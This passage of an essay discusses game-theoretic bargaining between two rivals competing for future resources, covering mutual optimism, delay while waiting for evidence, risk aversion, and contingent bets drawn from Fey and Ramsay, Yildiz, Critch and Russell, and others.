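Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. When B refuses 2,500 units, A learns that B is strong, and A would then gladly raise its offer to 6,500. The two countries fight only because the game doesn't allow a second offer. If they had a "hot line", Fey and Ramsay argued, at least one would want to call the other and propose terms that would avoid the war.

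This works if B has only two possible levels of strength, but can fail if there are more. Suppose B's chance of winning may be 25%, 50% or 75%, and fighting costs each side 10% of the prize. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is at the highest level and a one in three chance that it is at the middle level. A's best first offer is one that only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A now thinks there is about a 47% chance that B is at the highest level. If A can then make one last offer, its best offer is still one the strongest B will refuse. Slantchev and Tarar add that if A can always reopen talks and B can never fight without A's consent, A has no reason to concede anything.

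### When either side can start a war

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) objected that Slantchev and Tarar had proved their point by definition. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when q is below k, but k is just the level below which A makes the risky offer. Suppose A thinks there is a 78% chance that B is strong. A then puts its own chance of prevailing at about 39%, and would accept about 3,380 units rather than fight. A strong B would accept 6,500. That leaves 120 units to spare, so mutual optimism has not closed the bargaining range, but A still makes the low offer and the deal fails.

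Fey and Ramsay also think that mutual optimism requires private information on both sides, while in Slantchev and Tarar's model B knows everything. Under a common restriction on what B may infer from an unexpected offer, a weak B will sometimes refuse too if there is even a small chance that A is slightly stronger or weaker than B expects. Optimism and war then no longer coincide exactly, although such refusals are rare when the uncertainty is small.

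Fey and Ramsay's main point was about who can start a war. In the 2011 paper, they dropped their earlier assumption and let either side start one. They found that if one side might have evidence that makes it prefer war to a given settlement, some risk of war is unavoidable in equilibrium, at least if the sides don't randomise their choices. This holds even if the other side isn't optimistic. They compared this to an office shared by two students, where the light may often be on when both are there, even though either could have switched it on.

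In one of their examples, each of two countries is equally likely to have a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. A country with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating an unprepared one but only a 30% chance against one with the defence. All other matches are even, and the alternative to war is an even split of the prize. A country with either the weapon or the defence puts its chance of winning at about 57%. If fighting costs 5% of the prize, either would seem to have reason to fight.

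Only countries with the weapon attack. A country with the defence reasons that its choice matters only if the other side isn't going to attack anyway. In that case the other side doesn't have the weapon, so the defence is useless and the odds are even. Two countries with the defence therefore stay at peace despite their mutual optimism, whereas a country with the weapon attacks an unprepared one that expects to lose.

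*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) shows that rational countries may fight even when neither is optimistic. Suppose a third of countries have a hidden weakness, a sound country has a 65% chance of beating a weak one and an even chance against another sound one, and fighting brings each side losses equal to 10% of the prize. A sound country then has a 55% chance of beating an unknown opponent, so fighting is worth 45% of the prize and it would rather keep its half. But if it expects every sound country to attack, its own choice matters only when its opponent is weak, because a sound opponent will start a war anyway. Attacking a weak opponent is worth 55% of the prize, so it attacks. The countries could also all stay at peace if each expected the others to.

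### Whether any procedure can guarantee a deal

A and B might try to improve on a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, for example by using sealed bids or a mediator. By the revelation principle, they could reach the outcome of any such procedure by reporting their private information to a neutral party, under rules that give them no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this kind always leads to a deal, no other procedure does either.

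In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this method to study a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, applied the method to war. They allowed either side to walk away even after seeing the proposed terms, because no court can enforce an agreement between states. Some bargaining procedures always lead to peace when rivals are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting, but none does when they are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of fighting are low. The result about strength is perhaps more surprising than the one about trade, because two countries always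 save the costs of war by settling, whereas a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from trading.

Suppose A and B have linear values, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other. A strong side beats a weak one 70% of the time, equal sides have even odds, and each side loses the equivalent of 4% of the prize by fighting. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength puts its chance of winning at 60%, so it wants at least 56% of the prize.

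A procedure that always led to a deal would have to give B the same number of units on average whether B reported being strong or weak, because otherwise B would make whichever report got it more units. The same is true of A. Since a strong side needs at least 5,600 units on average, a weak side must get as much, so the procedure would have to hand out at least 11,200 units when there are only 10,000. It could guarantee a deal only if there were enough units to give both sides what a strong side needs.

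Fey and Ramsay's 2011 rejoinder uses the same kind of example, with A making a single offer. A strong B refuses every offer that A is willing to make, even when A is weak. A strong B that knows A is weak expects to win 70% of the time, so it would accept only if A kept no more than 3,400 units. A weak A does better by asking for almost 5,400, which a weak B will accept and a strong B will refuse, because this is worth about 4,000 units to A on average. A and B therefore fight at least half the time, although mutual optimism closes the bargaining range only when both are strong, which is a quarter of the time.

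An outsider could contribute the missing 1,200 units, and Fey and Ramsay suggest that a third country or an international organisation might subsidise peace in this way. This would not help A and B much, because they are competing for nearly all future resources and nobody else will have much to give.

Risk aversion is a better solution. If A and B have logarithmic utility, they can agree to an even split without asking how strong either is. Both will accept it as long as neither could have evidence that puts its own chance of prevailing above about 92%. The stronger side could perhaps have bargained for more, but neither side can gain by lying about its strength when the terms don't depend on it.

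Similar problems could arise between advanced AI systems. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) considers the inability to commit and private information to be the most plausible of Fearon's three explanations for war.

### What A and B can force on each other

Neither A nor B can force the other to divide the future in advance. If A wants to share the future and B wants to compete, B can keep recruiting supporters and developing technology, and A must keep up or fall behind. Without B's agreement, A can settle the contest only by surrendering. Slantchev and Tarar's objection therefore applies to A and B at least as well as to countries on the brink of war.

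Fey and Ramsay's assumption that fighting is public also fits A and B badly. A war usually begins at a moment that everyone can identify, but competition over the future is already under way and continues unless someone stops it. A and B could compete for years without either publicly refusing an offer, so neither would have a clear occasion to ask what it can infer from the other's willingness to gamble. The terms would also probably depend on which side asked for them first, since asking first may look like weakness.

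Even so, part of their proof applies. Suppose A and B have linear values and their estimates add up to too much for any division to satisfy both. If they are rational and have a common prior, this cannot be common knowledge, for the same reason that they cannot both openly prefer the gamble to an even split. At least one side must have some doubt about how strong the other is or what it knows. If A and B talked until no such doubt remained and still found that no division would satisfy both, they must have started from different priors or reasoned badly.

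Slantchev and Tarar's model also describes A and B imperfectly, because nobody has set a date for the last offer and both sides can make proposals. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that when one side does not have all the bargaining power, there may be equilibria in which nobody risks a low offer. But A and B do have a deadline of sorts, because a side that has already prevailed has little reason to share. They don't know when that deadline will come, so either might make a low offer, believing it will have time to make a better one.

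The 2011 rejoinder matters most for proposals that fix the shares in advance. Suppose someone suggests that A and B promise each other half. If A has linear values and puts its chance of prevailing at 60%, it will refuse, even if B agrees with this estimate and would accept the deal. There is no mutual optimism here, and the two could still agree on 6,000 units for A and 4,000 for B without either changing its estimate.

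## Waiting for events to prove the other side wrong

A and B can turn down a division today without committing to the gamble, because they can bargain again next year. Each may think that events are moving its way and that the other will soon have to admit it. Both may then refuse terms they would have accepted if today had been their last chance.

### Optimism that lasts

Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* shows that two people often agree without delay even when both expect a better deal later. In his model, they divide a sum that shrinks the longer they take to agree. At each date, one of them is chosen at random to propose a division, and the other accepts it or waits for the next date. If they never agree, both get nothing. Bargaining power is the chance of being the proposer, which is valuable because the proposer can keep whatever further delay would destroy. The two start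 from different priors about who will propose, and this is common knowledge.

Suppose two sides have 10,000 units to divide and lose 30% of what remains each year they wait. Each side is certain it will make every future offer. If next year is the last chance to agree, each expects to take all of the remaining 7,000 units. They would need 14,000 units to settle today, so they wait. But if they have four chances to agree, they settle immediately.

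| Year | Units left | What each expects from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3,570 | They agree |
| 1 | 7,000 | 3,430 | They would agree |
| 2 | 4,900 | 3,430 | They would wait |
| 3 | 3,430 | 0 | The proposer would take everything |

In year 1, each would refuse anything less than 3,430 units, because each is certain of getting that much in year 3. So even someone who is sure of proposing in year 1 expects to keep only 3,570. In year 0, the two together need 7,140 units, and they have 10,000 to divide. Yildiz proved more generally that if both will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately, because each knows the other will remain stubborn and so expects little from a later deal.

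This is less reassuring for A and B than it sounds, because bargaining power is worth something only if the other side eventually accepts an offer, while a side that prevails needs nobody's consent. Yildiz acknowledged this difference. If each person is sure of soon being able to leave with more than half of the total, the other's stubbornness does nothing to lower that expectation, and they may never agree. So lasting optimism about who will prevail can leave no deal that both sides would accept, even though lasting optimism about who will dictate a deal's terms need not prevent one.

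### Optimists who expect the other side to learn

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) changed one assumption so that the two people learn about their bargaining power by watching who gets to propose. Someone who expects to propose most of the time also expects the other to notice this and give in. Yildiz suggested that the proposals could stand for the support of powerful third parties, such as a mediator who leans towards one side and then the other.

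Suppose each person starts out as if they had already watched ten rounds and proposed in eight of them. Each puts their own chance of proposing at 80%, so the two estimates add up to 160%. After 40 more rounds in which each proposes 20 times, both estimates fall to 56%. They learn quickly at first and more slowly later, and they reach a deal when the other's next change of mind is no longer worth waiting for.

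*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), which corrects an error in Yildiz's earlier proof, gives bounds on how long they wait before settling. If each round of delay destroys 10% of the total, they agree immediately. If each round destroys 0.1%, they settle between the 44th round and the 67th and lose between 4% and 7% of the total. If each round destroys only 0.01%, they wait between about 160 and 235 rounds but lose only about 2%. Patient people can therefore wait a very long time, but their loss approaches zero as they become more patient.

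The two sides settle before they agree about their bargaining power, when their estimates still add up to about 1.1. Both know from the start roughly when they will settle. When private information causes the delay, by contrast, a weak side usually gives in early and only a strong one holds out. Here both sides wait, even though, by their own beliefs, some agreement at the start would have been better for both.

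Someone with very firm opinions gives the other side little reason to wait. If each person's 80% rested on about 600 rounds instead of ten, they would agree immediately even if each round of delay lost them only 0.1%. John Thanassoulis found something similar for a seller and a buyer who disagree about whether a second buyer will turn up. If the seller is almost certain that one will, the buyer may give in, because the seller would take too long to learn otherwise. Yildiz noted that this makes it useful to seem both optimistic and hard to persuade. A movement could therefore gain by appearing dogmatic.

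There is suggestive evidence that people really delay for this reason. Yasutora Watanabe fitted a similar model to medical malpractice cases in Florida, which took 1.7 years to settle on average. According to Yildiz, the model fits the delays well if plaintiffs initially think they have a 96% chance of winning and defendants think the plaintiffs' chance is 30%. Plaintiffs won about half the time. But Watanabe inferred these beliefs from the cases rather than asking the litigants, so the fit shows only that learning and optimism could explain the delays.

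Whether A and B delay a deal depends on what each expects the other to learn. People who think careful reflection leads to their own values will expect their rivals to adopt those values eventually, so they have a reason to put off a deal even if no evidence about who will prevail ever arrives.

### Settling at the last minute

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, which economists call the deadline effect. In 2011, Democratic and Republican leaders agreed to raise the US debt ceiling on 31 July, three days before the Treasury might have defaulted. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, explain such delays by optimism. Whoever makes the last offer can demand nearly everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. If Ann and Bob each expect to get three quarters of a dollar at the deadline, they will wait unless waiting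 destroys at least a third of the dollar's value.

Elections can have the same effect, because they may shift bargaining power and then leave it unchanged for years. From 1947 to 1990, the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Optimism may be one reason, but politicians may also avoid laws that could lose them votes. The deadline effect has other explanations too. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, shows that a bargainer who has lost track of the date may rationally reject a final offer.

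Uncertainty about the deadline shortens the delay in Simsek and Yildiz's model. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment, the two sides settle immediately. This result may not apply to A and B, even though they don't know when one of them will prevail. In the model, both sides get nothing if they miss the deadline. If A and B haven't settled by the time one of them prevails, that one gets nearly everything, and each may think that it will probably be the one.

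### An example with two dates

Suppose A and B have linear values, and important evidence about their chances will arrive next year. Each is 90% sure that the evidence will favour it, which they can both be only if their priors differ. Whichever side it favours, both will then agree that this side has an 80% chance of prevailing and the other has 20%. With linear values, they will divide the 10,000 units in the same proportion. From waiting, each expects a share of

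0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The two expectations add up to 1.48, so A and B would need 14,800 units to settle today. They will wait unless the delay destroys at least 1 − 1/1.48 of the total, or about 32%.

Each side's estimate of its own chance of prevailing is also 74% today. Like any Bayesian, each side expects its own estimate to stay the same on average, but it expects the other side's to change a great deal. B now gives A a 26% chance of prevailing, and A expects that estimate to average 74% after the evidence arrives. B expects A's estimate of B's chance to rise by the same amount.

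If a contest used up no resources, two sides that each put their chance of winning at 74% could not agree on a fixed division today, even if no evidence were on its way. The prospect of evidence matters more when a contest would use up a lot. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 30% of the prize by fighting. If A and B had to settle today or fight, each would accept 4,400 units, so an even split would satisfy both. But if they can wait for the evidence, both expect to settle next year without a contest. Each therefore still expects 7,400 units from waiting and refuses the split.

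### News that destroys insurance

Waiting for evidence has a disadvantage in an ex ante division that it lacks in an ordinary negotiation, because A and B are using the division to insure themselves against what the evidence will reveal. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that public news can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have traded. He imagined people who own claims to corn that pay out only in certain weather. If someone announces next year's weather before the market opens, nobody can insure against it. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they had traded.

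Suppose A and B have logarithmic utility and agree that their odds are even, and someone is about to announce who will prevail. If they sign an even split first, each gets 5,000 units. If the announcement comes first, the winner will refuse to share, so each is left with a gamble worth 100 units. Each would therefore give up as much as 4,900 of its 5,000 units to have the announcement postponed until they had signed. An announcement after signing could do no harm, since a fixed share doesn't depend on who would have prevailed.

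Hirshleifer acknowledged that getting news early can be worthwhile if it helps people decide what to produce. For example, A and B might learn how to make better use of the resources. Evidence about who will prevail does not help them do this.

He also saw that people who disagree may want news for the opposite reason. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society as a way of finding fast horses. Each owner expects to win $90 in bets, too little to justify paying for the race alone, but several confident owners will gladly split the cost. Similarly, rivals who each expect to win may look forward to the evidence, or even pay to get it sooner, although it could destroy the insurance they both need.

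### How much a deal loses by waiting

Forethought proved that the expected surplus from a deal shrinks over time if both sides agree on the odds and revise them rationally. Suppose A has an 80% chance of prevailing, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus is 8,409 units today, and next year it will be either 6,016 or 9,353, which averages about 7,685. A shift toward more lopsided odds always lowers the surplus by more than an equal shift toward even odds raises it, because the surplus falls faster and faster as the odds become more lopsided.

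This overstates what A and B lose by waiting, provided that they do make a deal next year, because they will still have all 10,000 units to divide. If they always share the surplus equally, A gets 5,789 units by signing today, or either 6,989 or 5,308 by waiting until next year. A has logarithmic utility and values that gamble at about 6,091 units, so it would rather wait. B would get 4,211 today and values waiting at about 3,759. Together they value waiting at 9,850 units, so it wastes only about 150. Forethought concluded that the favourite has a reason to hold out and that the underdog can compensate it for signing early. Here B would have to offer A about 300 units more than an equal share of the surplus, and would still gain by offering up to about 450.

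Neither side loses anything by waiting if both have linear values, agree on the odds, lose no resources by delay and are sure to settle later. A's share then follows its chance of prevailing, which neither side expects to rise or fall. Waiting can even help mutually optimistic rivals with linear values. If no fixed division would satisfy them today, they give up nothing by waiting for evidence to bring their estimates together, and they may then be able to avoid any losses from the contest.

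For risk-averse rivals, the danger of waiting is that one side will prevail before they sign. The next table applies this to the two-date example, in which each side is 90% sure that the evidence will favour it. Either a large enough loss from delay or a large enough chance that one side prevails before they can meet again would persuade both to accept an even split today, as the last two columns show.

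| Utility, and how they would divide the units next year | Least each accepts today (units) | Loss from delay needed | Chance of a sudden end needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in proportion to the odds | 7,400 | 32% | No chance is enough |
| Logarithmic, in proportion to the odds | 6,964 | 28% | 16% |
| Logarithmic, sharing the surplus equally | 5,608 | 11% | 6% |

Risk aversion alone does little to make the two sides settle now. With logarithmic utility, each side would accept 912 units today if the only alternative were the gamble, but it wants several times as much if it can count on a deal next year. The later deal would provide most of the insurance, so neither side needs to settle now to get it. A moderate chance that there will be no later deal makes these rivals settle. The same chance makes no difference to rivals with linear values, because each values a sudden end to bargaining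 at 7,400 units, exactly as much as waiting.

### Whether a fixed date or an interim agreement would help

Setting a date for the settlement doesn't help by itself. In *Waiting to Persuade*, both sides already know the date, but they still wait because each expects to get better terms on that date than the other expects to give.

A deadline before the evidence arrives would work for risk-averse rivals if they could bind themselves to it. With logarithmic utility, both would accept an even split today if they could never negotiate again. But if they let the deadline pass and the evidence then made A a four-to-one favourite, a deal would still produce a surplus of 8,409 units, so both would want to reopen the talks. Because each knows this in advance, they have little reason to take the deadline seriously. Rivals with linear values and no contest costs would refuse an even split even if the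 deadline were binding.

An interim agreement is easier to reach but may prolong the delay. Suppose A and B promise each other at least 1,000 units whatever happens and continue to bargain over the other 8,000. If both have logarithmic utility, put their own chance of winning at 74%, and expect the winner to keep its promise, the value of the no-deal gamble rises from 912 units to about 5,080 for each side. Each now slightly prefers the gamble to an even split, so the chance of a sudden end no longer pushes them to settle. They may never agree on the remaining 8,000 units, but the interim agreement has removed most of the risk.

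Forethought discusses another kind of interim deal, covering only the resources likely to be useful in roughly the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign, since nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. However, a side that has become much stronger by the time such a deal expires can demand much better terms. Both sides know this, so they may spend the intervening years racing for a stronger position, and the deal may collapse before it ends. An expiry date could therefore give two optimistic rivals a day to wait for, as an election does.

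## Bets and shares that depend on who prevails

Disagreement can also make a deal easier, because people who disagree about the future can bet on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

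The bet is attractive only because they disagree so much. If both thought the two colours equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and they would do better to share. Each must be more than two thirds sure of their own colour to prefer the bet to half a cake.

A and B could make a similar bet by agreeing that whoever prevails will keep more than half of the 10,000 units and the loser will still get far more than 1 unit. Each side expects to prevail, so each expects the larger share.

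### A joint policy that favours the better predictor

Alice and Bob can't each get 27 by having the robot give their utilities fixed weights. Suppose it maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. If r is between a third and two thirds, it halves the cake whatever the colour. If r is above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if r is below a third, Bob always does.

Critch and Russell worked out what the robot should do instead. They call a policy Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. If A and B build a system to act for both of them, an efficient policy must always choose the action that maximises

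w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A(U_A) + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B(U_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two sides' starting weights, and P_A(observations) is the probability that A's beliefs assigned in advance to what the system has since observed, given its actions. E_A(U_A) is A's expected utility by A's own beliefs, and the other terms are the same for B. The system therefore judges each side's interests by that side's beliefs, and shifts weight towards whichever side predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake.

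The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Because A and B can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, so every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the two. Maximising that sum is equivalent to solving a problem in which the hidden toss of a weighted coin determines whether A's or B's picture of the world is true, and only that side's utility counts. A system solving this problem would revise the coin's odds by Bayes' rule as evidence arrived, and in the real problem, which has no coin, the revised odds are the new weights. A's weight rises when A's picture of the world predicted the evidence better than B's, which amounts to A winning a bet and implies no judgement that A's values are better.

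If the two sides have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to an older theorem by John Harsanyi. If they disagree repeatedly, the weights can change a great deal. Suppose ten independent events occur, each of which A had thought 60% likely and B 40% likely. The ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of 1.5 with each event, or by a factor of about 58 over all ten. B could lose nearly all its influence over a joint system by being moderately worse at forecasting.

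### Efficient shares for A and B

Let x be A's share if A prevails, which leaves 1 − x for B. A gives this outcome a probability of p_A, and B gives it 1 − p_B. With equal weights, the efficient x maximises

p_A × u(x) + (1 − p_B) × u(1 − x)

where u is the utility function. At the best x, moving a little more to A adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so

p_A × u′(x) = (1 − p_B) × u′(1 − x)

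where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more. Suppose that marginal utility is proportional to r^(−γ) for a party with r units. The number γ is called relative risk aversion, and is 1 for logarithmic utility, ½ for square-root utility and 0 for linear utility. Rearranging gives the ratio of A's share to B's if A prevails:

x / (1 − x) = (p_A / (1 − p_B))^(1/γ)

If B prevails, the same formula holds with A and B swapped. The fraction in brackets compares the two sides' estimates of the same outcome. If they agree on the odds, the fraction is 1, and each side gets half whoever prevails. A fixed share is then efficient, and neither side gains by betting. If both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, the formula gives the winner less than half.

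With logarithmic utility and equally optimistic sides, the winner's share is simply each side's estimate of its own chance. If both say 95%, the winner keeps 9,500 units and the loser gets 500. Each side's expected utility is

0.95 × log₁₀(9,500) + 0.05 × log₁₀(500) ≈ 3.91

Each side values the no-deal gamble at 3.80 and an even split at 3.70, so both would refuse an even split or any other fixed division, but accept this deal. The next table lists each side's certainty equivalents for the deal and the gamble, in units, based on that side's own beliefs.

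| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Loser gets (logarithmic) | Value of deal / gamble (logarithmic) | Loser gets (square root) | Value of deal / gamble (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 5,102 / 251 | 3,077 | 5,200 / 3,648 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 5,429 / 631 | 1,552 | 5,800 / 4,942 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 6,063 / 1,585 | 588 | 6,800 / 6,432 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 7,225 / 3,981 | 122 | 8,200 / 8,118 |
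| 95% | 500 | 8,199 / 6,310 | 28 | 9,050 / 9,035 |

Betting adds little when the disagreement is mild. If each side puts its chance of prevailing at 60%, the contingent deal is worth only 102 or 200 units more than an even split, which both sides would accept anyway. At 95% each, the sides need the bet to reach a deal, but it moves the deal towards winner-takes-all. With square-root utility, the loser keeps less than 0.3% of the resources, and each side values the deal at only about 15 units more than the gamble. With linear utility, even the slightest optimism makes it efficient for the winner to take everything, which is what would have happened without a deal.

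A and B can bet less than the formula gives. With logarithmic utility and estimates of 95%, both would accept any deal that gave the winner at least about 6,510 units, so the loser could keep nearly 3,500 instead of 500. With square-root utility, they could agree to leave the loser at most about 88 units.

Equal weights don't always produce an acceptable deal. Suppose A thinks it has a 95% chance of prevailing and B thinks its own chance is 50%, roughly as Russia and Japan did in 1904. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, A would get 66% if it prevailed and 9% if it didn't. A values this deal at 3.77, slightly less than the gamble. If A has twice B's weight, it gets 79% if it prevails and 17% if it doesn't, which it values at 3.86. B values the same deal at 3.62, far more than the 2 it expects from the gamble. The two sides would still have to bargain over the weights, much as they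 would over a fixed division.

### Choosing an event to settle the bet

A and B disagree about who will prevail, so that is the natural thing for them to bet on, but they can settle the bet only by going through the contest. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) includes a story about two economists with the same problem. Joe Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100, but they could learn the answer only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

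For value systems with linear utility, a bet can only help by avoiding the losses from a contest. For example, two sides might be contesting 10,000 units, with each putting its chance of winning at 60% and expecting to lose 5% of the prize by fighting. Each then values the contest at 5,500 units, so no fixed division satisfies both. But if they could find some other event that each was 60% sure would go its way, they could bet all 10,000 units on it. Each would value that bet at 6,000 units, so both would prefer it to fighting.

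In principle, the two sides could bet on any question they disagree about enough. Critch and Russell mention a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. But two well-informed organisations will seldom be 95% sure of opposite answers to a question that someone can soon settle, unless the question concerns their own prospects. A and B might therefore bet on an early sign of who is ahead, such as which of them first reaches a technical milestone, or on a trial contest of strength.

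An early sign is less reliable than the final result, which weakens the disagreement. Suppose both sides agree that whoever would eventually prevail has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone first. A side that is 95% sure of prevailing then gives itself only a 77% chance of winning the bet:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

With logarithmic utility, the best deal based on this milestone gives each side an expected utility of about 3.77, so both would prefer the gamble. For them to accept a deal, the milestone would have to identify the eventual winner about 86% of the time. A and B might not find a milestone that reliable until the contest is nearly over.

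If A and B disagree because each thinks its own values are right and that the right values tend to prevail, they could instead bet on whose values are right. Forethought suggests that an AI system could settle such bets. The parties would choose a developer they both roughly trust, word the question in advance, agree on a date, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. They could also cancel the bet if the model reached no verdict. Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. This could be difficult for A and B, since committed believers may take an unwelcome verdict as a sign of a biased judge.

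### Racing for the larger share

A contingent share gives each side a reason to improve its chance of prevailing, whereas a fixed share doesn't, at least if the side trusts the deal to hold. With logarithmic utility, prevailing is worth 4 more than losing if there is no deal, and about 1.28 more if the winner keeps 95%, so each extra percentage point of winning chance is worth about a third as much as it would be without a deal. If the winner keeps only 65%, the difference falls to about 0.27, which is another reason to bet no more than necessary.

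If utility is the square root of one's share and each side puts its own chance of prevailing at 95%, the efficient deal does little to slow a race. Prevailing is worth 94.6 more than losing under the deal, compared with 99 without it. For linear values, the deal makes no difference. The value systems that most need a bet to reach agreement therefore keep nearly all their incentive to compete.

Critch and Russell hoped to prevent a race between countries. They worry that countries that cannot agree on how to run a shared AI system will each build their own, and that neither will have enough time to make its system safe. Critch (2017) argues in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that easier bargaining would make cooperation more likely. That may be true, but a deal that rewarded the first country to reach a technical milestone could speed up the race to it.

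A bet on something neither side can influence, like the colour of the cake, would be safer. But A and B are likely to disagree most about their own abilities and efforts, which they can influence. A jointly owned system that shifts weight towards the better predictor raises a similar problem, because a side could gain influence by making its own forecasts come true. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where the owners keep some control after building the system.

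### What an offer to bet reveals

The no-trade theorem implies that two rational sides with a common prior should not openly agree to a bet like Alice and Bob's merely because they have different evidence. Critch and Russell avoid this difficulty by assuming that both sides know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. Their theorem therefore covers disagreements that remain after discussion, which between rational people require different priors.

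Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example of how much two stated opinions can reveal. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. The other person probably drew black, so someone who drew black will say even, expecting a total of zero, and someone who drew white will say odd, expecting a total of one. If both say odd, both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong. They would realise this as soon as they heard each other's answers.

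In the same way, A and B might both want to bet until each sees how eager the other is. An offer to bet can still help them reach a deal, whether or not the other side accepts it. If A lowers its estimate from 95% to 80% after seeing B's offer, and B does the same after A's reply, two sides with logarithmic utility can agree to an even split.

Offers can also reveal whether a side is exaggerating its confidence. A side that demands a large fixed share because it claims to be 95% sure of winning should gladly accept 95% if it wins and 5% if it loses. If it secretly thinks the odds are even and has logarithmic utility, it values that deal at only about 2,180 units, less than half of what it would get from an even split.

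Even so, A and B could not safely announce their estimates and let the equal-weights formula set the shares. Suppose both are 95% sure of winning and B says so. If A also tells the truth, it gets 95% if it prevails and 5% if it doesn't. If A claims to be only 50% sure, it gets 91% and 34% in those two cases. A loses a little in the outcome it expects but gains a lot in the other, which raises its expected utility from 3.91 to 3.94. A confident side therefore does better to understate its confidence under this formula, whereas rivals bargaining over a fixed division have reason to exaggerate theirs.

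### Relying on the winner to pay

If the bet is on who prevails, the loser has to rely on the winner's honesty, because it cannot force the winner to hand over its share. Critch and Russell note that contracts with built-in bets could lead to more successful negotiations only if both sides still honour them after learning who won.

A contingent deal is easier to honour than an even split. If each side puts its own chance of prevailing at 95%, the winner owes 500 units instead of 5,000. With logarithmic utility, breaking the promise would raise the winner's utility by about 0.02, compared with 0.30 if it owed half. The deal also requires little trust. A side that means to keep its own promise will prefer the deal to the gamble as long as it thinks there is at least a 16% chance that the other would keep its promise too. However, a side that intends to break its promise would also be willing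 to sign.

Settling the bet earlier creates another problem, because the side that wins the bet is then more likely to break the agreement. Suppose A and B use a milestone that identifies the eventual winner about 86% of the time, just reliable enough for both to accept. The winner of the bet is due about 8,270 units and the loser about 1,730. If A reaches the milestone first, its estimate of its own chance rises from 95% to over 99%. It now values the gamble at about 9,270 units, more than it is due under the deal, so it would rather break the deal and continue the contest. If A loses the bet, its estimate falls to about 75% and it values the gamble at only about 1,010 units, so it would rather keep the deal. Unless A and B secure payment in advance, an early event may settle the bet without preventing the contest.

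### Whether gains from contradictory beliefs are real

Even if both sides keep their word, betting may not make them better off. If each side puts its own chance of prevailing at 95%, each values the contingent deal at about 8,200 units, although there are only 10,000 to divide. If the true odds are even, the deal is worth about 2,180 units to each, compared with 5,000 for an even split.

Economists usually consider a change an improvement if everyone affected prefers it (the Pareto principle). Mongin argued that this agreement does not count in favour of a change when people's reasons for wanting it conflict, and called such cases "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hate the country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience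 without disturbing it.

In Mongin's formal version, two people have opposite beliefs and opposite preferences, which cancel out so that the two people agree. A and B are in the same position if each prefers a 95% bet to an even split because it thinks it will almost certainly prevail. But Mongin didn't think such spurious agreement gives an observer a reason to oppose what people want; their conflicting reasons only leave the question open.

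Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that permits insurance but not pure betting. In one of their examples, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because each prefers the other fruit. In another, Ann and Bill bet on next year's oil price because each thinks the other is wrong about it. The two exchanges are mathematically the same, but the bet depends on beliefs that can't both be right, while the fruit swap depends only on tastes, which can't be mistaken. Under the test, a change is an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs and there is some single belief that, if shared, would lead them all to prefer it.

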